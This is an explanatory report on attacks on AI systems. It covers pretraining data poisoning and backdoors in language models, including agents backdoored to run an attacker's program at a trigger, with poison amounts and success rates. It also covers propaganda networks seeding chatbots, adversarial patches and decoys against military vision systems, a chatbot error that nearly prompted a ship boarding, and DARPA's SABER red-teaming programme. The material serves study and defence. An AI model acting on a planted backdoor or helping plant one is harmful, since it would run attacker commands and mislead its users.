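Together, the two studies do not show that 190,000 spam comments would plant a backdoor. The comments that Graf and colleagues tracked through the filters averaged 37.5 words of fluent English, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were mostly random tokens and many times longer. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about products.

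### What survives the making of a chatbot

An earlier experiment did follow the poison through to a finished chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers, much as companies do. The researchers, from Meta, Google DeepMind and two universities, tried four aims separately:

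- Gibberish at a trigger. The finished chatbots produced it for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger.
- Repeating the prompt at a trigger, which could expose confidential instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- Complying with harmful requests at a trigger. This did not measurably survive.
- Favouring one product or one false fact over another, with no trigger at all. The models kept a consistent bias, for example towards HP printers over Epson ones.

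The third aim failed, whereas backdoors outlasted safety training in the Anthropic experiment described under TrojAI. The results may differ because Anthropic's team planted its backdoors after pretraining, with a great deal of poisoned material. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their own models were too weak to learn such a complicated response. The trigger still affected those models, which often produced incoherent text when they encountered it.

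The fourth result is more worrying than the gibberish, because it would affect every user who asks about the subject, and companies have an obvious motive to attempt it. It's also easy to overstate, because Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, which is a more sensitive test than reading what a chatbot writes.

They also looked for the smallest amount of poisoned text that would work. Gibberish clearly survived when 0.001% of the text was poisoned, which is a million tokens out of 100 billion. The later experiment used 420,000 tokens, which is the same order of magnitude, although the documents were different.

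Two studies from 2026 had conflicting results on how model size affects poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model favoured the planted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After chatbot training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The test used only 60 comparisons, so the remaining gap amounts to one or two of them. The smallest models kept about 40% of the effect after chatbot training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

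Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite with agents, which are models that act on a computer by typing commands. The team, mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then used clean data to train the models as agents. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program when the trigger appeared. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on a victim's machine, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest, which had 4 billion weights. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

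These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so an agent that obeyed in 8% of attempts would score about 93%. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

The same team then reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, still ten times as many as had sufficed for gibberish. With 32 attempts at each prompt, as before, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. An attacker probably needs many more to produce useful behaviour that survives clean training.

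| Study | Largest model | Poison | Aim | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 0.1% | Gibberish | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.1% | Harmful answers | No measurable effect |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 0.00016% (250 documents) | Gibberish | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | Brand preference | About 3 points above a clean model |
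| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.1% | Running a command, natural trigger | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | Running a command, rare trigger | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts |

Both trends may be right. Chatbot training includes many ordinary questions and opinions, which could erase a mild preference for a brand, and a bigger model may learn more from them. The same training never includes the backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and whether it is correct matters for models hundreds of times larger.

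### The Pravda network

Propagandists were already publishing in bulk before these experiments. The Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, traces to Moscow. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing themselves, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). According to the copy of NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages.

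Few people read the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Because the network published so much for so few readers, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the material was meant for machines, a tactic they called "LLM grooming". In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. That caution is sensible, since the operators of a cheap automated network might publish millions of articles simply because they can.

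A false story can get from such a site into a chatbot's answer in two ways. In the first, a crawler saves the page, the page passes the developer's filters, and the model learns the claim during pretraining. This takes months, and the claim competes with everything else in the training data. The developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

The second way works through web search rather than training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks about the news. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. One well-placed page is enough to influence the answer, and it can do so on the day it appears, but the effect ends when the search engine drops the page. Only the first way is strictly data poisoning, because fetched text does not change the model.

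If an answer links to a Pravda page, the story almost certainly came from a search, but if it repeats the story without a source, the story could have come from a search or training data. NewsGuard's description of the network's strategy refers to "retrieved data", which suggests search (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Sadeghi, who now works for the security company Alethea, likewise defines grooming in terms of what AI systems retrieve and synthesise.

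### Why two audits disagreed

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to back up the claim.

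The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and based three on false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The questions about debunked claims produced no Pravda links in 96 answers, while NewsGuard's produced 14 in 160 and those about obscure stories produced 20 in 160. An audit that uses only obscure stories will therefore find more Pravda links than one that also includes widely debunked claims, and neither is evidence of what people actually ask.

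The two teams also used different methods. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using questions designed to slip past the chatbots' safety filters, and of counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. They could not check this in detail because NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring rules. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later study left out. The second test came nearly seven weeks after the press covered NewsGuard's report, which gave companies time to block the worst sites, though there is no evidence that they did.

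Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a user asks about an invented laboratory in Armenia, the only matching pages may come from whoever invented it. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all types of question, whereas the links appeared only for narrow ones.

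That argument is weaker than the data behind it. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish on subjects nobody else covers, so grooming may work through data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists can create voids on purpose. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how stories from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread through fringe sites until their peculiar terms dominate the search results.

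The breakdown by chatbot also fits neither theory well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or gone along with a leading question. It was also the least consistent chatbot, contradicting itself in 17% of comparisons between repeated answers, which looks more like guessing than a firmly planted belief.

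The low rate is not entirely reassuring. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing the claim, about a third presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which might be enough to satisfy a propagandist.

Later tests gave mixed results. A small retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025), published in November 2025, found no Pravda sources. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's stories as false and linked to fact-checkers. UTS calls the test anecdotal, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) show in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* that one of the two stories, about President Zelensky banning the social network Truth Social, had already produced no Pravda links in April. NewsGuard, by contrast, reported in August 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false news claims of all kinds 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. A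 chatbot that searches the web will sometimes find only bad pages, and over the same year the share of questions the ten chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

### Filters, provenance and source ranking

Developers already filter web text heavily, which probably stops the crudest poison. But Zhang and colleagues point out that planted product claims are written in ordinary English and contain nothing a filter could recognise. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as plain prose worked much better than the more conspicuous kind, which imitated a chat. An attack that needs only a fixed number of documents is also harder to filter out. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter removes 99% of those published, the attacker needs to publish 25,000, which a network with Pravda's output can do in less than three days.

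Another defence is provenance, the record of where each document came from. Hashes and digital signatures prove that a file hasn't changed since a trusted person approved it, but they can't show that its contents are true, and nobody ever approved most of the web. Graf and colleagues suggest some easier checks for web text: treating comments separately from the article above them, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing two crawls of the same page to find text that outsiders have added.

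Ranking sources matters most for text that a chatbot fetches. A search engine can demote or block a known propaganda site within hours, without anyone retraining a model, but new domains are cheap. Alyukov and colleagues also propose that search engines attach a warning to queries with few reliable results and pass it on to the chatbot, and that news organisations publish something on the neglected subjects. Publishing on those subjects would address the cause, but reporters would have to spend time on made-up stories.

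Hu and colleagues favour checking what agents do. A backdoored agent has to run a harmful command whatever the trigger was, and software can isolate the agent or ask a person to confirm risky actions.

### Official guidance and military users

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies treat both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks as viable threats that need no great skill. They recommend hashes for every item in a dataset, digital signatures on every revision, and a tamper-proof log of where data came from. They advise organisations that buy a finished model to ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. They also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled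 data properly not to use it for now.

The agencies admit that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering at web scale, which they call "a best-effort endeavor". Some of their specific advice is now outdated or was weak from the start. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided these are few. Five months later, the 250-document experiment showed that a backdoor took hold equally well with 22 times as much clean text. For crawled data, they suggest trusting an item only if many websites carry it. This would stop someone who had bought a handful of lapsed domains, but the Pravda network publishes the same stories on about 150 domains. They also treat an abrupt change in a system's performance as a sign of attack, but this check would miss a backdoor that never affects ordinary inputs.

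The guidance is aimed largely at defence. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases best practices for AI data security* calls it critically relevant to the Defense Department, national security systems and their suppliers. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose military products build on the same kind of web-trained models as their public chatbots. The Pentagon did not choose the pretraining text and can't realistically inspect it. If several services rely on one model, a single successful poisoning affects all of them.

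Running a chatbot on a closed military network stops it from fetching a Pravda article from the live web, but the model keeps whatever it learned before installation. A trigger could still arrive in a captured document or foreign news report that an analyst pastes into the prompt. The buyer would then depend on detectors like TrojAI's, which nobody has shown to work on the largest commercial models.

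No public evidence so far shows that anyone has planted a backdoor in a commercial chatbot through its pretraining data. An opponent who wants to mislead an analyst this year has quicker options, such as planting false reports where a military system will collect them.

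## Decoys, camouflage and false data against military AI

Armies have long hidden equipment and built fake targets, and they now have to deceive software as well as people. Satellite photographs show Russia trying to do this by laying tyres on its bombers and painting fake bombers on the ground. The evidence that such tricks have deceived an AI system in combat is much weaker, because armies rarely admit to being deceived and the side using the trick seldom learns how it affected the opponent's software.

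The table grades the evidence for the main cases. "Documented" means photographs or published test results exist. "Officially asserted" means a named official has described the case without publishing data, and "inferred" means outsiders have deduced it from the circumstances.

| Case | Did it happen? | Did it deceive an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Marines in disguise, in a DARPA test | Officially asserted | Officially asserted |
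| Tyres on Russian bombers | Documented | Officially asserted for image-recognition models in general; no evidence for any weapon |
| Painted aircraft and repainted warships | Documented | Purpose inferred; no evidence of an effect |
| Printed patches on a Jeep, in a RAND test | Documented | Documented, but only at low altitude |
| Near-boarding of a Chinese ship | Reported by anonymous sources | Nobody has alleged deception |

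### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The best-known story about fooling military AI comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, told Scharre about a test in Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads notice people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to train it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one advanced behind a fir tree.

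The model had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of these looked like one. Engineers call this distributional shift, meaning that the inputs in use differ from those in training. The Marines had carried out an evasion attack on the model without any computation or access to its internals.

The story rests on one witness. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) repeats it from Scharre's book. The sample is also small, with at most six separate attempts, because at least two pairs approached together. A detector that caught a third of such approaches would still miss six in a row about 9% of the time. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on more postures might well spot a somersault, but an opponent can still choose a disguise after the engineers have finished collecting their training data.

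### Tyres on Russian bombers

In autumn 2023, tyres appeared on Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Ukraine had by then received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, whose seekers use infrared cameras to find the target at the end of the flight. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* explains that such seekers are attractive because radio jamming does not affect them and they emit no signal that could reveal the missile.

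An image-matching seeker carries a stored picture of what it should find. It takes its own picture, slides the stored one across it, and computes a score at each position. The makers keep the details secret, but a standard textbook score is:

match = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here rᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the stored picture, sᵢ is its brightness in the new one, and r̄ and s̄ are the average brightnesses of the two pictures. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated pictures score about 0. Altering the pattern lowers the score, but making the whole scene brighter does not.

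Suppose the stored picture is a strip of eight pixels across a warm wing on cold tarmac: 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0. Tyres at the temperature of the tarmac hide the middle of the wing, so the camera records 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0. The match score falls from 1 to 0.58, and a seeker with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the target.

The effect depends on what the stored picture shows. If it covers the whole airfield, including runways and buildings, a few covered wings hardly change the match score. A missile that flies to the coordinates of a parking stand doesn't need to match images. Image matching also doesn't require machine learning, since Tomahawk cruise missiles used a form of it in the 1980s.

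The official evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a think-tank event in 2024. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above once tyres cover its wings. The War Zone's headline presents this as confirmation of Russia's motive, but Moore was making a general point about retraining models and did not describe any missile missing its target. A year earlier, the outlet's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* had argued for the same motive, though it said only that tyres "could well be calculated" to break up an aircraft's infrared signature.

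Others thought the tyres might shield the aircraft from small drones. Aussiedlerbote's *The enigma surrounding the Russian plane with tire coverings* quotes a NATO official who told CNN that the alliance suspected "drone defense" but was not certain it worked. Establishing whether the tyres work would require comparing how often weapons missed covered and uncovered aircraft, and The War Zone cites no such figures.

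Any advantage might also be brief, because Ukraine could photograph a bomber with tyres on its wings and store that picture instead. A trained model would have to be retrained on newly labelled pictures. Moore complained that if this took six months, the opponent could put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

### Paint, silhouettes and dummy targets

Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside the real aircraft, and a submarine silhouette with a fake sail has appeared at a naval base. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, large parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships were blacked out with infrared-suppressing paint at around the time Ukraine began to use Storm Shadow missiles. The timing fits an attempt to defeat the missile's target recognition, but paint can also mislead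 a drone pilot or an analyst viewing satellite images.

Ukraine and Russia have both used physical decoys, Ukraine more than Russia. A good decoy is a form of spoofing that may draw a missile whether a person or a model picks the target, so a strike on one is weak evidence that an AI system was fooled. Such strikes will become stronger evidence as cheap drones with AI targeting spread, because some will choose their targets with no person watching.

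Decoys can also overload the people who check a model's findings. If an analyst needs ten minutes to examine each aircraft that the software reports, 20 real aircraft take a little over three hours. If the opponent adds 180 convincing dummies, checking all 200 takes about 33 hours. The defender could train the model on pictures of the dummies so that it rejects them, but somebody would first have to work out which aircraft are fake.

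Simple dummies may not remain convincing. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that decoys would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it. In a 2026 RAND study of future warfare, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to make things easier to find by combining data from many sensors, but they think armies trying to hide can still compete if they invest in deception. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises their findings, including that AI itself could be used to coordinate deception campaigns.

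### RAND's tests of hiding from AI

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, tested whether the attacks in academic papers would help someone hide from military AI. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which an American force searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software examines all three feeds, and people review what it finds. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset.

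The team first measured how much the enemy would need to know to attack a model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker without the network's weights had to train a surrogate model.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
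| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The researchers consider such attacks impractical partly because of their "high knowledge requirements". These results only weakly support that reason, since an attacker with no knowledge did only ten percentage points worse. The researchers suspect that CIFAR-10's pictures are so uniform that the attacker's surrogate closely resembled the target. A military data set would be harder to imitate, but the experiment does not show how much harder.

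One possible defence was to train three models on a third of the data each and keep two in reserve in case a spy stole the first, but this lowered accuracy. Against an ignorant attacker, each of the three was only 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

The stronger evidence comes from a field test in which the researchers drove a Jeep with printed patches around high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors. The patches cut detection almost to zero when they were added digitally to the images. Outdoors, they confused the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not make out the pattern from higher up. The researchers concluded that a patch might have to be as large as a football field on a real battlefield.

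A patch's size in the image depends on the camera as well as the altitude. A longer lens magnifies both the vehicle and the patch, so a high-flying aircraft with one might capture a patch as clearly as the drone did at 100 feet. But the detector's owner can shrink the image before running the model on it. If the detector can recognise a vehicle from a few coarse pixels, the attacker has very little room for a pattern.

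The researchers also calculated the effect of a patch that hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. Like the calculation for road signs, this assumes that frames are independent, so the real gaps could be longer.

Patches look far more dangerous in simulated tests. In GARD's driving simulator, a patch made a detector almost useless on images taken from above. That agrees with RAND's digital result, but the simulation leaves out the step at which RAND's patches failed. Posters that fooled two production cars in 2025 showed that newer attacks also transfer better between models. But the cars passed close to large posters, and better transfer does not help if the camera cannot resolve the pattern.

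Paint does not change the picture from an imaging radar, so the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. One-foot-wide reflectors on vehicles lowered the detector's score from 57% to 32%, but the score rose to 56% after the team retrained the model on such images. The bright spots would also attract attention, perhaps prompting the searcher to send an aircraft with a camera.

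Simple distortions disrupted one speech system more than a computed attack did. The system, which identified Mandarin speakers, was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under the computed attack, which was designed to mislead transcription software with static too faint to hear. Ordinary static lowered accuracy to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The computed attack failed when researchers sent it over a radio, but the transmission added so much static that the software could not transcribe even unaltered clips.

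A search that combines sensors should be harder to fool, because a printed patch doesn't affect radar. However, the researchers warn against a simple majority vote among the sensors. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times, each time erasing the record of the person's earlier movement. Several sensors can therefore fail together without any attacker.

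### What the 2022 finding leaves out

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The evidence supports this well for printed patches seen from the air. But they left out decoys, which armies actually use, and attacks through a computer network. Distance and weather don't hinder an intruder who can alter the image after the camera records it.

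Other reviews consider network attacks more practical. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study to argue that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and says conventional hacking of AI systems is often easier for someone who already has access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says strong cyber defence is the US Air Force's first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

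The RAND team's optimism also depends on quick repairs. They estimated that once somebody noticed an attack, engineers could write a countermeasure in days or weeks and install it within hours, so an attacker could use each trick only once. Moore's remark about six months suggests that armed forces may be much slower. Noticing the attack could take even longer, because a model that fails to detect a vehicle produces no alert.

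### How false data could reach a commander

Decision-support systems combine reports from many sources into a summary, a warning or a list of possible targets for commanders. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, helped with targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that such systems become more useful as they take in more data, which encourages armies to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. Each added source is also another place to plant false information, and the article lists synthetic images and forged documents among the possible tools for doing so.

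The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Jing'an, claimed to have followed more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft by comparing public ship and flight data. Much of such data comes from the vessels themselves, which broadcast their identity and position by radio. The basic system for ships cannot verify these broadcasts, so a crew can transmit a false position or another ship's name. The RAND team noted that a transmitter can also deceive radar by recording and altering its pulses to put false objects into the image, and that these would fool human analysts as well as AI.

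Repetition can make one falsehood look like strong evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a ship carries weapons parts, or odds of 1 to 99. A website then publishes a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the ship carries them as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 10 to 99, or about 9%. If three websites publish such reports independently, the odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. But if all three copied one forged document, the correct figure is still about 9%. Software that counts the websites without tracing their source would give a commander a false alarm with a high confidence score.

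As with the Pravda network and public chatbots, none of this requires access to the training data. A military system can check information against secret sources, although these may not cover an obscure cargo.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that the false intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

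Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look as if they had been through the usual checks. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the report and stopped the operation.

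The chatbot made a mistake, and people acted on it without checking. No published account suggests that China or anyone else planted false data or altered the manifest.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Homeland Security Newswire uses the incident to illustrate the dangers of mixing data sources and writes that the supposed components were going to Iran, but CNN did not say where the ship was bound.

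The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another failure that no opponent caused, in which the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Verification would also help against planted data, but the ship case shows how late it can come when a report looks official.

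### Whether attacks on AI could start a conflict

The British foreign ministry paid for *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND's European arm of how such failures could affect relations between states. The study, published eleven days after CNN's story, concerns strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines this as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

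The researchers analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. From these, RAND concludes that:

- Allies and opponents may take British defence less seriously if they believe its AI is vulnerable, even if nobody attacks it.
- Attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first over the side that defends.
- A state may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to find out who was responsible.
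- Cheaper tools may let non-state groups take part, which makes it even harder to identify the attacker.
- An attack on conventional command systems could accidentally disrupt nuclear ones that share equipment with them.

The claim that attacks are hard to tell from malfunctions has the best support. AI systems often fail on their own, and a successful deception may leave no trace. Suppose a warning system has 19 ordinary failures a year and one caused by an opponent. Without other evidence, the chance that any given failure was an attack is 5%. If officials in a crisis believe the opponent has become ten times as active, their estimate rises to 10 in 29, or about a third. A malfunction is still more likely, but a government that expects war may act before it knows the cause. The case of the Chinese ship shows that an ordinary error can lead a military to move its forces.

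The claim that attacks on AI favour the offence is much more doubtful. Tyres, paint and decoys mostly protect things from attack, so the deceptions seen so far have helped defenders. Burdette and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen cyber defence, which could make military networks more resilient in the long run. An attack could still help an aggressor if it blinded a warning system just before a strike, but the aggressor would need reliable access to a system that its owner keeps secret.

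Researchers also disagree about how far AI changes the risk of escalation. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that military AI outside nuclear forces may leave leaders less time to decide, and that opaque recommendations can bias them towards acting. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability. It says escalation depends on what an attack destroys and whom it kills, although AI leaves more room for error and misjudgement. Both positions rely heavily on scenarios and expert judgement because few real cases are public.

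The danger to nuclear command depends on facts that governments keep secret, such as which conventional and nuclear systems share equipment and how much they rely on AI. Non-state groups are a more plausible threat to public data, which anyone can falsify, than to a closed military sensor.

RAND recommends that governments raise the issue in international talks on AI, share information about incidents with allies, and train experts outside the technical services. It also recommends that they review serious incidents, make AI systems more robust, and prepare fallbacks for when those systems fail. Reviews and fallbacks also help after ordinary malfunctions, so they would be worth having even if deliberate attacks prove rare.

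RAND also advises states to agree on communication channels with their opponents and to set clear red lines. A channel could have been useful if American troops had boarded the Chinese ship. Red lines are harder to apply, because a government that threatens to retaliate for an attack on its AI first has to establish that an attack took place.

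## SABER: DARPA's field tests of attacks on military AI

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is a two-year DARPA programme that attacks self-driving vehicles and drones in field exercises to find out how badly an opponent could disrupt them. DARPA first announced it in January 2025, in the contract notice *Future Program* (2025), and the earliest known contracts began in February 2026. No results were public by early December 2026, but DARPA has published the programme's design, including a scoring formula under which an attack's score can improve without the attack doing any more damage.

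### Why laboratory results were not enough

By 2025, researchers had found many ways to fool AI, but mostly in experiments where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warned that these results might not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, says the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

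DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published success rates as an upper bound on how often a real attack would work. A real attack has several steps, and a laboratory experiment usually tests only the last. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a store of training data, a 40% chance that the engineers then train on the planted images, and a 60% chance that the retrained model fails where the attacker wants it to. A paper might report the 60%, but the whole attack would work only 12% of the time.

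DARPA's claim that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings is fair for military equipment, at least on the public record. Researchers had fooled production cars, but those were civilian, and the attackers in RAND's Jeep test had full knowledge of the detectors.

DARPA's proposed remedy is operational testing: trying out a system in conditions close to those it will face in use, with people playing the enemy. The Pentagon already tests its equipment against hackers this way. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation for bidders by the Army officer who manages the programme, lists six stages of such cyber testing, from working out the security requirements to a simulated enemy attack. For AI, Bastian found only rough versions of the first three.

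SABER is supposed to fill the gap by building a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. The team will use what the military calls counter-AI techniques, which degrade or mislead an opponent's AI.

### Eight points of attack

Bastian complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". A drone's model depends on sensors, data links, a training database and the software that installs updates, and an attacker may find one of these easier to reach than the model. Bastian's presentation marks eight points of attack. The last column of the table matches them to the terms used for the other cases.

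| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, while the system collects training data | Changes the scene so that the data are misleading | Data poisoning |
| Sensors | Interferes with them directly | Spoofing or jamming |
| Link from sensor to database | Corrupts the data on the way | Data poisoning |
| Training database | Breaks in and alters the data | Data poisoning |
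| Model file | Changes the model itself | Model poisoning, possibly a backdoor |
| Live data reaching the model | Degrades the feed | Evasion or plain disruption |
| Finished model | Probes it to extract information | Theft that helps later attacks |
| Surroundings, while the system is in use | Places a patch or a backdoor trigger | Evasion, or activation of a backdoor |

The red team can reach these points with physical objects, computed adversarial attacks, hacking and electronic warfare, which here means disturbing sensors with radio waves, light or other emissions. Bastian told bidders that no previous work had combined all four. Combining them is useful because one method can supply what another lacks. For example, a hacker who copies the model's weights from a vehicle gives the team white-box access, which lets the team compute a much better patch.

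A patch left in a field is subject to the same changes in light, weather and viewing angle as an altered road sign. DARPA suggested that bidders might develop a glare-resistant, colour-accurate printing material that soldiers could put in place quickly.

Every attack has to work through the AI. The red team may hack a vehicle to change the model's weights so that it steers badly, but it may not hack the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercise from turning into an ordinary cyber test. It also means SABER cannot show whether the AI is the weakest part of the vehicle, and a real enemy would hack the steering directly if that were easier.

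DARPA also limited the programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that interpret data, such as object detectors. It expects these models to be common in military systems soon. SABER excludes language models, so its results will not cover chatbots like the one behind the false report on the Chinese ship. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing language models but neglecting "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems.

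### What the red team knows

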